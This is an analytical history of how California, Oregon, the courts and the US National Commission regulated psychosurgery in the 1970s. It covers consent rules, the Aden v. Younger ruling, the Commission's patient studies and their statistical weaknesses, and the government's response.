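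A patient who wanted psychosurgery had to consent in writing, after the doctor had explained the procedure, the disorder, the alternatives, the hazards and how uncertain the benefits were. The doctor also had to give an explanation to a relative or guardian. Other treatments had to be exhausted, and the surgery had to be "critically needed". Three appointed physicians, two of them board-certified specialists, then examined the patient. All three had to agree with the treating doctor's conclusions and find that the patient had the capacity to consent. The surgeon could not operate until at least 72 hours after the patient's written consent. A doctor who broke these rules risked a penalty of up to $10,000 and the loss of their licence.

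California's committee consisted only of physicians, so doctor-patient confidentiality clearly covered its proceedings, which was an advantage for patients who feared exposure. Zwerdling nevertheless thought that a court should decide on capacity, since courts had traditionally done so and the operation was irreversible. The unanimity rule partly meets this objection, because one physician with doubts could stop an operation. But three doctors can easily share an assumption that a lawyer or a layperson would question.

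The two states differed most over patients who could not decide for themselves. In California, nobody could consent to psychosurgery on behalf of a person who lacked capacity, and the 1976 act that replaced AB 4481 barred it for anyone under 18. The act also provided that neither guardianship nor a diagnosis of mental illness by itself ruled out capacity.

In 1974 California passed a separate law requiring a court order for psychosurgery on people held under the penal code. The warden or superintendent had to petition a judge and name the disorder that justified the operation. The judge appointed an independent medical expert, and a public defender if the prisoner could not pay for a lawyer. The judge first decided whether the prisoner was capable of consenting and had consented, and then had to find that the operation would be beneficial, that a compelling interest justified it, that no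 less onerous alternative existed, and that it followed sound medical practice. The legislature enacted this law after *Kaimowitz* and plainly did not accept that confinement alone makes consent impossible.

### *Aden v. Younger*

Doctors resisted AB 4481 from the start. Several hospitals suspended both treatments, and two physicians and a patient receiving ECT sued. On 30 December 1974, two days before the law was due to take effect, a San Diego judge temporarily blocked its enforcement. The challenge reached the California Court of Appeal as *Aden v. Younger* (1976). One petitioner, under the name Betty Roe, wanted psychosurgery, and another, Jane Doe, expected to need more ECT. Unlike in Detroit, where the state had proposed the operation, these patients were seeking treatment that the state was obstructing.

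The judges agreed with the Detroit court that the Constitution protects the privacy of the mind, but added that mental illness can itself limit a person's thinking. If the state puts obstacles between patients and a treatment they need and want, "their freedom of thought remains impaired because they cannot get treatment". The judges accepted that California was not trying to control what anyone thought, but some patients would be refused treatment, and others might not seek it if officials would learn of their condition. The state therefore had to show that each part of the law was necessary to a compelling interest and used the least drastic means. The judges rejected a general constitutional right to care for one's own health, so this demanding test depended on both treatments acting on thought and feeling.

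The judges then separated review of the patient's consent from review of the treatment's merits. They upheld review of consent for every kind of patient, reasoning that mental patients are more likely than others to lack capacity and that the label "voluntary" often means only that a patient did not formally protest at being admitted.

The California Court of Appeal doubted that anyone could ever adequately confirm that a detained patient's consent was voluntary. *Kaimowitz* had concluded from a similar doubt that such patients could not have experimental psychosurgery at all. The California court instead let the committee decide for them, which keeps a possible treatment available. The committee's three doctors can judge whether an operation is sensible, but their approval does not make the patient's consent any more voluntary.

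For psychosurgery, the judges allowed a committee to overrule the treating doctor and even a patient who was competent, was not detained and had truly agreed. They reasoned that the operation was experimental, dangerous and irreversible, and that money damages could not make up for a bad result. They added that the treating doctor might not be the most objective judge of the patient's capacity or of an experimental procedure. The state could therefore make psychosurgery a last resort and require the committee to agree.

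The same argument failed for ECT. The judges acknowledged that ECT causes memory loss and that nobody fully understood how it worked, but they considered it an established treatment that relieved acute depression and was less hazardous than psychosurgery. They reasoned that once a committee had confirmed that the patient was competent and willing, the patient and the doctor were best placed to decide whether to go ahead.

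The distinction is sensible, but the judges had little evidence for it. The state had argued that the court needed to hear evidence about the treatments, but the judges declined, saying the case concerned how patients consent and not how well the treatments work. Yet their answer depended on how dangerous and experimental each treatment was. For psychosurgery they relied heavily on the *Kaimowitz* opinion, which drew on 1973 testimony about amygdalotomy for aggression, but Roe wanted a different operation. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report noted in 1977 that *Aden* seemed to leave room for different rules if researchers validated some of the techniques. On that reading, better evidence for an operation would weaken the state's case for letting a committee overrule a competent patient.

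The judges upheld review of psychosurgery's merits in principle, but they struck down the sections on both treatments because of their drafting. They found the phrase "critically needed" too vague, asking whether it would cover a patient who could not keep a job or a marriage, or one whose severe psychosis was stable. Telling a relative about the patient's disorder invaded the patient's privacy and protected nobody, since the law gave the relative no standing to assert the patient's rights. The law also did not provide adequate notice of a hearing on competence and voluntariness. Fixing these defects would have meant rewriting the sections, which the judges left to the legislature.

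The replacement, passed later in 1976 and in force from 1977, kept the three physicians and the 72-hour wait. The hospital appointed only one of the three, and the local mental health director appointed the other two. The physicians now had to agree that the operation was "definitely indicated", rather than "critically needed", and that it was the least drastic alternative available. The new wording concerned how sure the physicians were and, like the old wording, did not specify how ill a patient had to be.

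### What became of the two systems

California has kept this arrangement. *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (Chandler, Cabrera and colleagues, 2021) describes much the same rules: three physicians must personally examine the patient and agree unanimously, and no minor may have psychosurgery. The law defines psychosurgery broadly, as lobotomy and "all other forms of brain surgery" meant to modify thoughts, feelings or behaviour rather than to treat a known physical disease of the brain. On a plain reading, that would include implanting electrodes.

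Chandler and colleagues criticize definitions that depend on whether a disease is physical. A patient with a visible brain disorder may be just as vulnerable as one without, and researchers keep finding physical changes in conditions that doctors class as mental.

*The Prefrontal Lobotomy in Oregon* (Baumann, 2014) reports that Oregon's short-lived board received only six requests between 1973 and 1981. The board approved one, and that operation "proved to be a failure". By comparison, surgeons performed about 130 lobotomies on Oregon State Hospital patients between 1947 and 1954.

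Six requests is a low number even for the 1970s. Estimates from the time put the national total at roughly 400 to 500 psychosurgery operations a year, and Oregon had about 1% of the population, so at the national rate the board might have seen thirty or more requests. The hearing may have deterred doctors, or patients may have gone to other states. Oregon's surgeons may also have had little interest, since a few surgeons performed a large share of the country's operations. The board did not approve five of the six requests, which suggests that its review was more than a formality, but six cases are too few to show whether it chose well.

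In 1981 the legislature abolished the system. According to its history note, *Oregon § 426.740*, one of the sections of the Oregon Revised Statutes that had set up the review scheme, was repealed that year by an act that also amended the medical licensing law. The legislature's reasons are uncertain. A board with less than one case a year was hard to justify, and the only operation it approved had failed, but neither fact required a ban. Four years earlier, the Commission had predicted that Oregon's model would be secure against constitutional challenge.

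Oregon's medical board may now refuse, suspend or revoke a doctor's licence for performing psychosurgery, under *ORS 677.190* of the Oregon Revised Statutes. The provision makes no exception for patients who consent. It defines psychosurgery as an operation designed to produce an irreversible lesion or destroy brain tissue, primarily to alter thoughts, emotions or behaviour, and it exempts surgery for conditions such as tumours, epilepsy and some chronic pain. The same section protects doctors who use unproven "alternative" treatments, as long as these carry no more risk than the standard ones. *Chapter 426* of the statutes separately prohibits psychosurgery on committed patients.

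Because the definition requires permanent damage, it does not rule out deep brain stimulation. The Oregon Medical Board's policy statement *Deep Brain Stimulation & Functional Neurosurgery* (2013, amended 2023) calls stimulation an accepted, evidence-based treatment and confirms that a qualified doctor who meets the standard of care will not face discipline for using it. But a doctor in Oregon who performs a cingulotomy for depression risks losing their licence, even if the patient is a competent adult who wants the operation. In California, the same patient can have it if three physicians agree.

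## What the US National Commission found in patients, 1974 to 1977

Oregon, California and the courts had all made rules for psychosurgery with very little independent evidence of how patients fared. Senator Beall proposed a moratorium partly to get that evidence. While it lasted, a commission would have followed up enough individual cases for an "objective scientific evaluation". The Senate dropped the moratorium, and a House-Senate conference then reduced the rest of his proposal to an instruction to study the subject. Surgeons could therefore go on operating during the study.

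The instruction became part of the National Research Act, which President Nixon signed on 12 July 1974. The act created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, whose eleven members included doctors, psychologists, lawyers, ethicists and Dorothy Height, the president of the National Council of Negro Women. The commission had to investigate how surgeons had used psychosurgery, judge the need for it, and recommend the circumstances, "if any", in which it was appropriate. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Determination of Secretary Regarding Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978) records that, besides the charges about dissidents and minorities, Congress had heard allegations that surgeons operated without adequate evidence of safety or adequate protection for patients' rights.

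In June 1975 the Commission asked a group of consultants how to gather the facts. They proposed a survey of practice and an independent examination of patients. One of them, the neuropsychologist Allan Mirsky, later led one of the examinations. The consultants knew that a team examining patients years after surgery would have to rely on the surgeon's and psychiatrist's records of their earlier condition, but thought the examination would still answer some pressing questions. Congress had specified a study period of five years, up to the end of 1972, but the Commission widened it to 1965–1975 to get more patients and longer follow-up.

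### Valenstein's survey

Elliot Valenstein, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, carried out the survey. He estimated the number of operations mainly from a questionnaire that John Donnelly had sent to 1,901 neurosurgeons for the American Psychiatric Association. The 1,428 who replied together reported an average of 324 operations a year between 1971 and 1973. Scaling up for those who had not replied gave 414. That calculation used a response rate of 78%, but 1,428 out of 1,901 is 75%, which would give about 430. Both estimates depend on the assumption that surgeons who didn't reply operated as often as those who did. Donnelly told the Commission there were about 500 operations a year. Relative to population, British surgeons operated about twice as often as American ones, and Australian surgeons three times as often.

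Four surgeons performed 48% of the operations reported in 1973. Surgeons who did no more than three a year accounted for about a quarter of the total, and many averaged only one. Valenstein doubted that surgeons who operated so rarely could keep up their skill.

The published evidence was poor. A computer search found about 700 articles, of which 152 reported results from people who had direct contact with the patients or their records. Of those 152, 82 gave no results from any objective test, and another 16 gave only an IQ score. Valenstein rated each article's design from 1, the best, to 6, for a report that only described patients and had no comparison group. Only 26 articles concerned American operations. Almost 90% of these scored 4 or worse, and 41% scored 6, so only about three scored better than 4. At most 27% of the surgeons who performed psychosurgery published their results.

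Valenstein found general agreement in these articles that people with severe depression, anxiety or obsessions were the most likely to improve, and people with seriously disordered thinking were less likely to. Authors disagreed about people with schizophrenia and about violent people without clear brain damage, the group at issue in the Detroit case. Because most of the studies were weak, the agreement mainly shows what surgeons and psychiatrists believed.

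Valenstein got his data on race from letters from some of the most active psychosurgeons. Among 600 of their patients, one was Black, two were Asian American and six were Hispanic. Black Americans made up about 11% of the population, so a representative group would have included more than 60. Valenstein found only seven operations on children since 1970, and the only prisoners he found were the three at Vacaville, California, in 1972. Women made up 56% of patients, roughly their share of people with the diagnoses for which surgeons operated. Most patients were middle class and were referred by psychiatrists in private practice.

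The surgeons supplied the racial count themselves. One of them, M. Hunter Brown, told the Commission that he and a colleague had reviewed 600 cases in 1974 and found one Black patient and six Hispanic patients, which appears to be the same count. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by a few miscounted cases, and nobody who commented on the Commission's report submitted evidence against it. Jesse Barber, a Black neurosurgeon at Howard University, drew a different lesson from the rarity of Black patients. He told a Commission-funded conference on minorities and human experiments that opposition to psychosurgery was keeping minority patients from a treatment that might help them.

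The figures for prisoners and children are less reliable, because Valenstein relied largely on published reports and most surgeons did not publish. He also found no reliable data on how many patients lived in institutions. The survey weakened the charge that surgeons were singling out Black Americans, but it could not show how often they operated on confined people such as Louis Smith.

### The two patient studies

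Mirsky and Maressa Orzack, both at Boston University, led a team of psychologists, psychiatrists, neurologists and social workers. They examined 27 people two to nine years after surgery. Ten had undergone prefrontal operations by ultrasound. Eight had undergone orbital undercutting, which cuts fibres beneath the frontal lobes. Seven had lesions in the cingulate region, some with other lesions nearby, and two had undergone a form of leucotomy. Most suffered from depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. For comparison, the team tested eight people who had not had surgery, matched by age, sex, and the type and length of their illness.

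The neuropsychologists Hans-Lukas Teuber and Suzanne Corkin and the neurologist Thomas Twitchell, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), were already studying one surgeon's cingulotomy patients when the Commission paid them to speed up and expand the work. They examined 34 people, 18 both before and after surgery and 16 only afterwards, with follow-up of four to 18 months. Teuber's team took no part in deciding who should have the operation. Unlike the Boston team, it could compare the patients it had seen before surgery with their own earlier scores.

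The table gives the numerical outcomes in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report. The last column gives a 95% interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the count if the patients were a random sample.

| Patients | Result | Number | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all | Very favourable | 14 of 27 | 52% | 34% to 69% |
| Boston, all | At least moderate improvement | 21 of 27 | 78% | 59% to 89% |
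| MIT, persistent pain | Complete or nearly complete relief | 9 of 11 | 82% | 52% to 95% |
| MIT, depression | Full or partial relief | 5 of 7 | 71% | 36% to 92% |

The other 16 MIT patients had obsessive-compulsive disorder or other psychiatric conditions, and the Commission described their results only as "mixed". Six of the 27 Boston patients did not improve even moderately, and some of those got worse.

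Even when patients' symptoms improved, their outward lives changed only a little. The Boston team found no significant change in employment or marriage. At MIT, the number of patients with jobs rose from 15 to 18, with four more women and one fewer man working.

The Commission concluded that more than half of the 61 patients had improved significantly. Whether that is true depends on which results count as significant improvement. The 14 very favourable Boston results, nine successes in pain and five in depression total 28, or 46%. To reach a majority, at least three of the 16 "mixed" patients must also count as successes. If moderate improvement in Boston is enough, the total is 35, or 57%, without any of the 16.

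### How the patients came to be studied

These intervals account only for chance, and the patients were far from a random sample. The Boston team needed surgeons with large practices who were willing to cooperate. Each surgeon wrote to his own patients, and the researchers learned a patient's name only if the patient signed and returned a consent form. The procedure protected privacy, and two institutional review boards (committees that must approve research on human subjects) had passed it. But a surgeon who feared bad publicity could decline to take part, and a patient who was dead, too ill to answer or angry with the surgeon was unlikely to be included.

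Even moderate selection of this kind could change the result a lot. Suppose that only 35% of all the surgeons' patients had done very well, and that those patients were twice as likely to take part as the rest. The researchers would then expect 52% of their participants to have done very well, which is what they found. Nobody knows whether selection was that strong, or whether dissatisfied patients were instead keener to take part.

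Selection was a smaller problem at MIT, where Teuber reported that four other men had undergone the operation but declined to be tested. But all his patients came from one surgeon. Together, the two studies covered four surgeons, not necessarily the busiest in the country, and none of them operated as rarely as once a year. All 61 patients were white, and most were middle-aged and had been ill for a long time. Neither study included children or patients who had undergone amygdalotomy for violence.

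The Boston team needed patients to return a consent form, so its study would have missed anyone who had killed themselves after surgery. Medical Xpress' *AANS* (2012), a news report on a later series of cingulotomies for obsessive-compulsive disorder, describes two suicides, one a few weeks after surgery and the other about a year after. Many such patients are severely depressed, so the operation may not have been to blame.

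### The evidence on harm

The Commission concluded that none of the 61 patients had suffered significant neurological or psychological impairment attributable to the surgery. But 61 patients are too few to show that serious harm is rare. Even if they had been a fair sample, the true rate could have been nearly 5%, because a group of 61 would have no cases about 4% of the time if one operation in twenty caused serious harm. At 400 operations a year, that rate would mean about 20 people seriously harmed annually.

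Three patients who had never had a brain injury or a convulsive disorder also began having seizures after their operations. One had a single seizure and another had three over several months, but the third needed continuous medication, so calling that case insignificant is hard to defend. Three cases in 61 is 5%, with an uncertainty interval of about 2% to 13%. Teuber's short follow-up may have missed others, since new cases of epilepsy continued to appear for at least two years after lobotomy.

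Both teams gave their patients tests of intelligence, attention, memory, spatial ability, verbal fluency and movement. Boston patients did worse than the controls on the Wisconsin Card Sorting task, in which people must work out a rule for sorting cards and then adapt when the rule changes. They more often kept following the old rule, a familiar sign of frontal lobe damage. In a task that required watching for a signal and ignoring everything else, patients with poor results from surgery made more false responses than the controls, while those with good results made fewer. Brain-wave recordings also showed some changes related to attention and reaction time.

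In the MIT study, patients did worse after surgery on only one test, a maze they had to learn by touch with a stylus, and this deficit generally shrank with time. Their scores rose on IQ tests and on a test of finding figures hidden in a drawing. Either relief from depression or having taken the tests before could explain the rise.

The largest differences at MIT were between patients who had received ECT before surgery and those who had not. The ECT patients did worse on tests of fluency, memory and face recognition, and those who had received more than 50 treatments had severe memory problems. The investigators suggested that surgery might be less risky than prolonged ECT. Teuber warned against blaming the ECT itself, because the patients who had received the most might also have been older or more severely ill.

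Tests like these can detect a large deficit, but they can easily miss a smaller one in a group this small. With 27 patients and eight controls, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, or 17 points of IQ. Teuber's comparison of patients with themselves was more sensitive, but he pointed out that years of illness and heavy treatment had already left many patients with so many handicaps that any further effect of surgery might be impossible to detect.

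### The critics and the investigators' own doubts

Several witnesses at the Commission's public hearing in June 1976 thought the evidence was too weak. Richard Thompson and John Flynn, speaking for a division of the American Psychological Association, said that neither animal research nor clinical reports justified treating psychosurgery as an accepted procedure. Gabe Kaimowitz, who had brought the Detroit case, thought the Commission had too little data to recommend anything. But Charles Fager, speaking for the neurosurgeons' associations, testified that his profession no longer considered the stereotactic operations experimental. His confidence is hard to justify given Valenstein's ratings of the literature.

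George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, objected in *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery* that the Commission had improved its results by including operations for the emotional response to pain. By his count, 15 of the 61 patients had pain, and 11 of them were successes. Without those 15 patients, the success rate fell to about 43%. These figures imply 31 successes in the whole group, just over half.

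Annas then pointed to the 20 people who had undergone psychosurgery more than once. He calculated that if each earlier operation counts as a failure, the success rate outside the pain group drops below 30%, lower than the rate Henry Beecher had reported for surgery working only as a placebo. His result matches 20 successes in 71 operations. However, the Commission counted 20 repeat patients among all 61, including the pain group, so Annas's calculation is right only if no pain patient had a second operation. A prospective patient could also use a rate per operation to judge how likely the first attempt is to work, but not to judge her chance of being better in the end.

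The comparison with Beecher's figure is the weakest part of Annas's argument, because a placebo rate from other patients with other diseases may be far too high for people who had been ill for years and had tried everything else. Annas's claim that the studies could not rule out a placebo effect is better supported. The Boston team used its eight controls to compare test performance, not recovery, so nobody could say how many of the 61 would have improved without surgery. Freeman's lobotomy figures were uninformative for the same reason. Annas also argued that surgeons worried about malpractice suits would not volunteer their worst cases.

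The investigators conceded much of this. Teuber said that the same operation might turn out differently with another surgeon, in other patients or on a healthy brain. The Commission added that the surgeons had taken a close and continuing interest in their patients, who were devoted to them, and that this relationship might explain a large part of the success. In a grant summary from the National Institute of Mental Health (1986), the MIT laboratory still advised "considerable caution" about the value of cingulotomy. It proposed to re-examine 179 patients over five years because a meaningful evaluation required a controlled, long-term study.

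The Commission claimed only "tentative evidence" that some forms of psychosurgery could help some patients, and partly for that reason it did not recommend a ban. The Commission's wording was fair. The two studies made it hard to maintain that every operation was useless or ruinous. Congressman Louis Stokes had come close to that view when he testified that no psychosurgery had ever succeeded. By November 1978 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare was saying that psychosurgery "has positive results and rarely has negative side effects", a stronger claim than the results from 61 selected patients could support.

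### Could the tests have detected a change in personality?

A person might keep her memory, vocabulary and IQ after an operation but stop caring about her work, her religion or her children. The tests of mental ability could not have detected this. Interviews with a relative or close friend were the most likely to reveal it, but the researchers used them mainly to judge whether symptoms and daily functioning had improved. For the 43 patients whom neither team had seen before surgery, the relative or friend also had to judge any change from memories that were sometimes years old.

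Robert Grimm, a neurologist in Oregon who thought psychosurgery acceptable for otherwise hopeless cases, had warned the Commission that subtle changes in personality and intellect might be hard to measure. Ernest Bates, a neurosurgeon in San Francisco, said that tests for psychological damage needed further development. But Donnelly, representing the American Psychiatric Association, said there was evidence that modern operations did not cause personality changes serious enough to outweigh the benefits.

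Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (1999), in *Alteration of Intention and Self-Initiated Action Associated With Bilateral Anterior Cingulotomy*, compared 18 people who had undergone cingulotomy for chronic pain with 20 pain patients who had not. They thought the early studies had used too few tests of each ability and had barely examined attention. They too found no difference in IQ, memory or language. They then counted each person's unprompted remarks during half an hour of an interview, and had people invent designs on paper and build objects from a construction toy. The surgical patients made fewer unprompted remarks, designs and objects. Using only the remark count and one test of attention, the researchers could tell which group a person belonged to about 84% of the time when they checked the method on people left out of the calculation.

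The researchers advised doctors to warn patients about reduced spontaneity, which patients might perceive as a change in personality. Their study also has weaknesses, because the examiners knew who had had surgery and the patients had chosen their own treatment. But in *Impairments of attention after cingulotomy* (1999), the same researchers tested 12 patients before surgery and again three and 12 months afterwards. This makes it less likely that the two groups in the earlier study had simply differed from the start. However, Ochsner et al. (2001) noted that investigators had reached conflicting results, and thought the deficits might be subtle and short-lived.

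The operation is meant to cause some emotional change. Cohen, Paul and colleagues (2001), in *Emotional and Personality Changes Following Cingulotomy*, gave pain patients questionnaires about mood and personality before and after surgery, and found less tension and anger afterwards. That is a relief for someone tormented by pain, but it could also mean that the person no longer gets angry about things that deserve it. A lower questionnaire score doesn't show which has happened.

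None of these researchers measured patients' values directly, but their results show that a person can score normally on a standard set of tests even when a trait that friends might well notice has changed. The normal scores of 1976 are therefore weak evidence that the patients' personalities were intact.

### What later approval can prove

The 14 Boston patients with the best results were enthusiastic about the operation and said they would have it again in similar circumstances. Of the MIT patients treated for pain or depression, all but two would recommend it to others, and all much preferred it to ECT. These statements deserve weight because the patients knew what their illness had been like and were at least as well placed as any outsider to say whether their suffering had stopped.

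Approval is much weaker evidence that the surgery did no damage because, as with Rylander's lobotomy patients, the operation may have removed the ability to notice or mind a loss. Suppose 90% of patients who benefit without loss approve afterwards, as do 80% of patients who have become indifferent to what they lost. If we initially thought these two outcomes equally likely, a patient's approval should raise our estimate of the chance of benefit without loss only from 50% to 53%.

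The 80% figure is invented, and the studies contain some evidence that approval meant more than this. In Boston, patients with poorer results had mixed feelings about the surgery, so the operations had not made everyone content with whatever happened to them. At MIT, however, patients with mixed results still supported their surgeon. They may have liked a doctor who stayed with them after others gave up, in which case their praise is weak evidence about the surgery.

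Two-thirds of Cohen and Kaplan's pain patients reported an overall benefit, and none said they were worse, although as a group they had become less spontaneous. The benefit may have been worth that loss, but the patients' approval does not show that they had noticed the loss.

Regret is more informative than approval, because an operation that dulls concern makes patients less likely to complain. Approval would be more informative if patients had said before surgery what they cared about most and which changes they would count as losses, and if someone who had known them well had compared those answers with how they lived afterwards. In these two studies, only the 18 people whom Teuber's team saw before their operations could have given such answers.

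## The Commission's recommendations and the government's response, 1977 onward

The National Commission completed its report in March 1977 and made eight recommendations. Some people had urged a ban, either because they expected officials to use psychosurgery as a political or social tool or because they thought it unsafe and useless. The Commission rejected a ban because the 61 patients had provided tentative evidence that some operations helped some people, and because the commissioners believed that "appropriate safeguards" could prevent misuse.

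The evidence for the first reason was thin, and there was almost none for the second. The Commission was relying on protections that most of the country did not yet have. Review in Oregon and California had barely begun, and the two committees in Detroit had failed.

The Commission rejected a ban on psychosurgery but would not call any psychosurgical operation "accepted practice". It wanted each operation to be reviewed as research is, even when a private surgeon was operating only to treat a patient.

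### A definition based on purpose

The Commission's definition, with its test of primary purpose, determined which operations needed this review. It covered surgery, implanted electrodes, the destruction or direct stimulation of brain tissue by any other means, and substances applied directly to the brain. It excluded treatment for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and brain tumours.

Under this test, implanting an electrode to stop a tremor is not psychosurgery, but implanting the same electrode to relieve depression is. Stahl, Cabrera and Gibb (2017), in *Should DBS for Psychiatric Disorders be Considered a Form of Psychosurgery?*, argue that the definition therefore covers psychiatric deep brain stimulation. A definition based on purpose still applies when surgeons find a gentler method, whereas Oregon's present law went out of date because its definition requires permanent damage.

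The definition's weakness is that surgeons describe their own purposes. Gabe Kaimowitz warned the Commission that if it permitted surgery for pain or epilepsy, surgeons would use those labels for experiments on behaviour. Changing "sole" to "primary" purpose made such relabelling harder, but someone still had to judge which purpose was primary. The definition also excluded movement-disorder surgery that changed a patient's personality as a side effect, even a foreseeable one.

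### The graded scheme

Every operation would need approval from an institutional review board (IRB) that the federal health department had approved specifically for psychosurgery. The IRB would have to find that the surgeon was competent, that the operation suited the patient, that doctors would examine the patient properly before and after it, and that the patient had given informed consent. A neurosurgeon, a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a psychologist would handle the technical questions. They would also have to be satisfied that the patient had given other treatments a fair trial, but patients would not have to continue a therapy once its risks outweighed its likely benefits. Oregon's law was stricter about trying other treatments first.

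The whole IRB would review consent. It could send an outside observer to the consent discussions or hold a hearing, which the patient could also demand. Otherwise the members would not learn the patient's name. Operations that had already passed an equally strict or stricter state review would not need a second one.

The Commission added further approvals for people who were less free or less able to decide.

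| Patient | IRB | National advisory board | Consent | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult outside an institution, able to consent | Required | Not required | The patient's | Not required |
| Adult living voluntarily in a mental institution, able to consent | Required | Must find "demonstrable benefit" for the patient's disorder | The patient's | Not required |
| Prisoner, involuntary patient, or adult with a legal guardian | Required, at a hospital separate from any place of confinement | Must find demonstrable benefit | The patient's, if able to consent | Required |
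| Adult unable to consent | Required | Must find demonstrable benefit | A guardian's, and the patient must not object | Required |
| Child | Required | Must find good reason to expect benefit in children | Both parents' if available, or a guardian's; a mature minor must not object | Required |

The national Psychosurgery Advisory Board was meant to stop surgeons from trying new operations first on people in institutions. It would look for evidence of benefit in patients with the same disorder who lived outside institutions, or in institutionalized patients who had the operation before 1977 or abroad. If neither was feasible, it could accept a persuasive scientific rationale. Demonstrable benefit was a lower standard than proof that an operation was safe and effective.

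Allowing researchers to rely on a rationale weakened the protection for confined people whom doctors considered violent. Most people with repeated violent attacks were in institutions, so researchers proposing an amygdalotomy could say that they had no patients outside institutions to study. Ernst Rodin's Detroit proposal might have reached the board this way, though the board and then a court would still have had to approve it.

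The Commission accepted the Detroit judges' view that confinement can weaken a person's ability to choose freely. But it thought an "unrebuttable presumption" that prisoners and detained patients could not consent would unfairly bar them from a possible treatment. The Commission noted that the Detroit court had heard evidence about amygdalotomy, whereas its own evidence concerned four other procedures. This difference in evidence is a reason to judge those four procedures differently, but it does not make a detained patient's consent any freer.

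The IRB and the court had to make sure that nobody had pressed a prisoner to consent by promising parole or release. This check might have missed the problem in Louis Smith's case, because he hoped for release even though apparently nobody had promised it. The required court hearing, with his own lawyer, would have been more useful, since the lawyer could have asked whether Michigan had any right to hold him.

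### The right to object

Under the Commission's recommendations, no surgeon could operate on an adult who objected, even if a court had declared the patient incompetent and a guardian had consented. Patients had to understand the operation to consent to it, but they could refuse it without understanding it or giving a good reason.

The imbalance is sensible because surgeons cannot undo an unwanted operation. If a confused patient refuses one that would have helped, doctors can ask again later, although the patient may suffer in the meantime. The rule would have prevented the lobotomy of Roman Tritz, the veteran whom orderlies held down. It would do less for patients too withdrawn, sedated or afraid of the staff to object, who would have to rely on the guardian, the IRB and the court.

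Children had a weaker version of this right. A "mature minor", a child with some capacity for rational judgment, could veto an operation, but the IRB only had to consider a younger child's feelings. The Commission admitted that it had seen no data to support operating on any child, but it declined to rule such operations out in case one proved safer than years of other treatment.

### The register and the sanctions

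The commissioners knew that two small studies could not settle whether psychosurgery was safe and effective. They proposed making it a "reportable operation", meaning that every case would go to a national register, much as doctors must report certain infectious diseases to the states. The register would record the patient's symptoms, diagnosis, history and outcome, and whether the patient was a child, a prisoner or in an institution. Congress would receive a summary each year.

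The main defect in the Commission's evidence was that the patients came from surgeons who had chosen to cooperate. Compulsory reporting would have partly fixed this. Surgeons might still have described their results too favourably, but they could not legally have left out their failures.

The last three recommendations concerned research and enforcement. The Commission encouraged the department to support further studies and asked it to punish violations with penalties up to the loss of federal money. It asked Congress to ensure that psychosurgery everywhere followed the new rules. It also asked Congress to bar federal agencies from conducting or funding psychosurgery unless their main concern was health care or biomedical and behavioural research, which would have excluded the Justice Department.

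### Patricia King's dissent

Patricia King, a law professor at Georgetown, agreed that a ban was wrong but thought the scheme gave too little protection to voluntary patients in institutions. She wanted a court to review their operations too. In her dissent, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published with the report, she noted that the Commission had no data on who these patients were or whether they differed from involuntary ones. She suggested that some might have agreed to enter an institution in exchange for reduced criminal charges. She argued that the Commission could not rule this out, though she did not claim it happened often.

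King also thought it "outrageous" to ask IRBs to decide whether people living in institutions had the capacity to consent. She said that if she sat on such a board, she would always vote to send the case to court until doctors knew more about the operations and the law of consent was more settled.

On the evidence the Commission had, King's position was the better one. King acknowledged the objection that more review could keep patients from a treatment they wanted, but this would have affected few people because surgeons performed so few operations. California's Court of Appeal had also doubted that the label "voluntary" meant much.

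She also abstained on the recommendation to encourage research, saying it added little and might make the report look like a warmer endorsement than the Commission intended.

### George Annas's objections

In April 1977 the health lawyer George Annas thought the recommendations could stand with some changes, but by the summer he had decided that the department should reject them. He argued that the whole report rested on a faulty definition of psychosurgery, which made the favourable finding possible only by including pain surgery, a generally uncontroversial procedure.

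The decision against a ban did not depend on a majority of patients benefiting, though, because the Commission claimed only that some forms of psychosurgery could help with certain disorders. Annas calculated a 43% success rate without the pain patients. If surgery caused those successes, that rate would support the Commission's claim nearly as well as a bare majority would. Annas's doubts about how the patients came to be studied and whether a placebo would have worked as well are more damaging, and they apply whether or not the pain patients are counted.

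There was also good reason to include pain surgery in the definition. Surgeons used cingulotomy for both pain and depression, so if the definition had excluded pain, they could have avoided regulation by labeling an operation for depression as pain surgery, which is the kind of labeling Kaimowitz feared. The Commission's mistake was to combine the results for pain and psychiatric illness when it announced that more than half of the patients had improved. It could have regulated both uses and still reported their results separately.

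Annas also wrote that psychosurgery that "works" was a greater danger to society than psychosurgery that does not, because institutions might use it on prisoners, dissidents and others whose behaviour they disliked. Yet the basic review requirement was to last only until a procedure had been shown to be safe and effective. He suggested deciding in advance whether to prohibit psychosurgery for purposes such as controlling violence, or to keep court review for some groups even after the operation had been shown to work. The Commission had said that the only legitimate purpose was to treat the individual patient, but doctors can describe much unwelcome behaviour as a disorder. Even good evidence that an operation makes someone less aggressive does not settle whether anyone should perform it for that reason.

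Annas also made more practical proposals. He wanted a respected statistician on the advisory board to guard against enthusiastic readings of weak results. He also wanted each patient to appear before the IRB in person, so that the IRB would not approve cases automatically. Under the Commission's scheme, IRB members might approve the consent of someone they had never met and could not name. This protected the patient's privacy but made it easier to miss that the patient was frightened or confused.

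### The department's answer

The 1974 Act required the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to decide by 21 November 1977 whether to take the administrative action that the Commission proposed, and to publish its reasons if it decided not to. The department responded almost a year late. In its *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978), it called the Commission's study "judicious" but declined to make the Commission's scheme compulsory for private surgeons.

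The department said it had "no clear authority" to regulate psychosurgery directly, since virtually all of it took place in private practice. The government had procedures for judging the safety and effectiveness of drugs and devices, but none for surgery. The Commission had suggested that Congress supply the authority, but the department decided not to ask for it. It reasoned that the operation was rare, often a last resort and usually beneficial, and that surgeons were not using it for social control or disproportionately on minorities.

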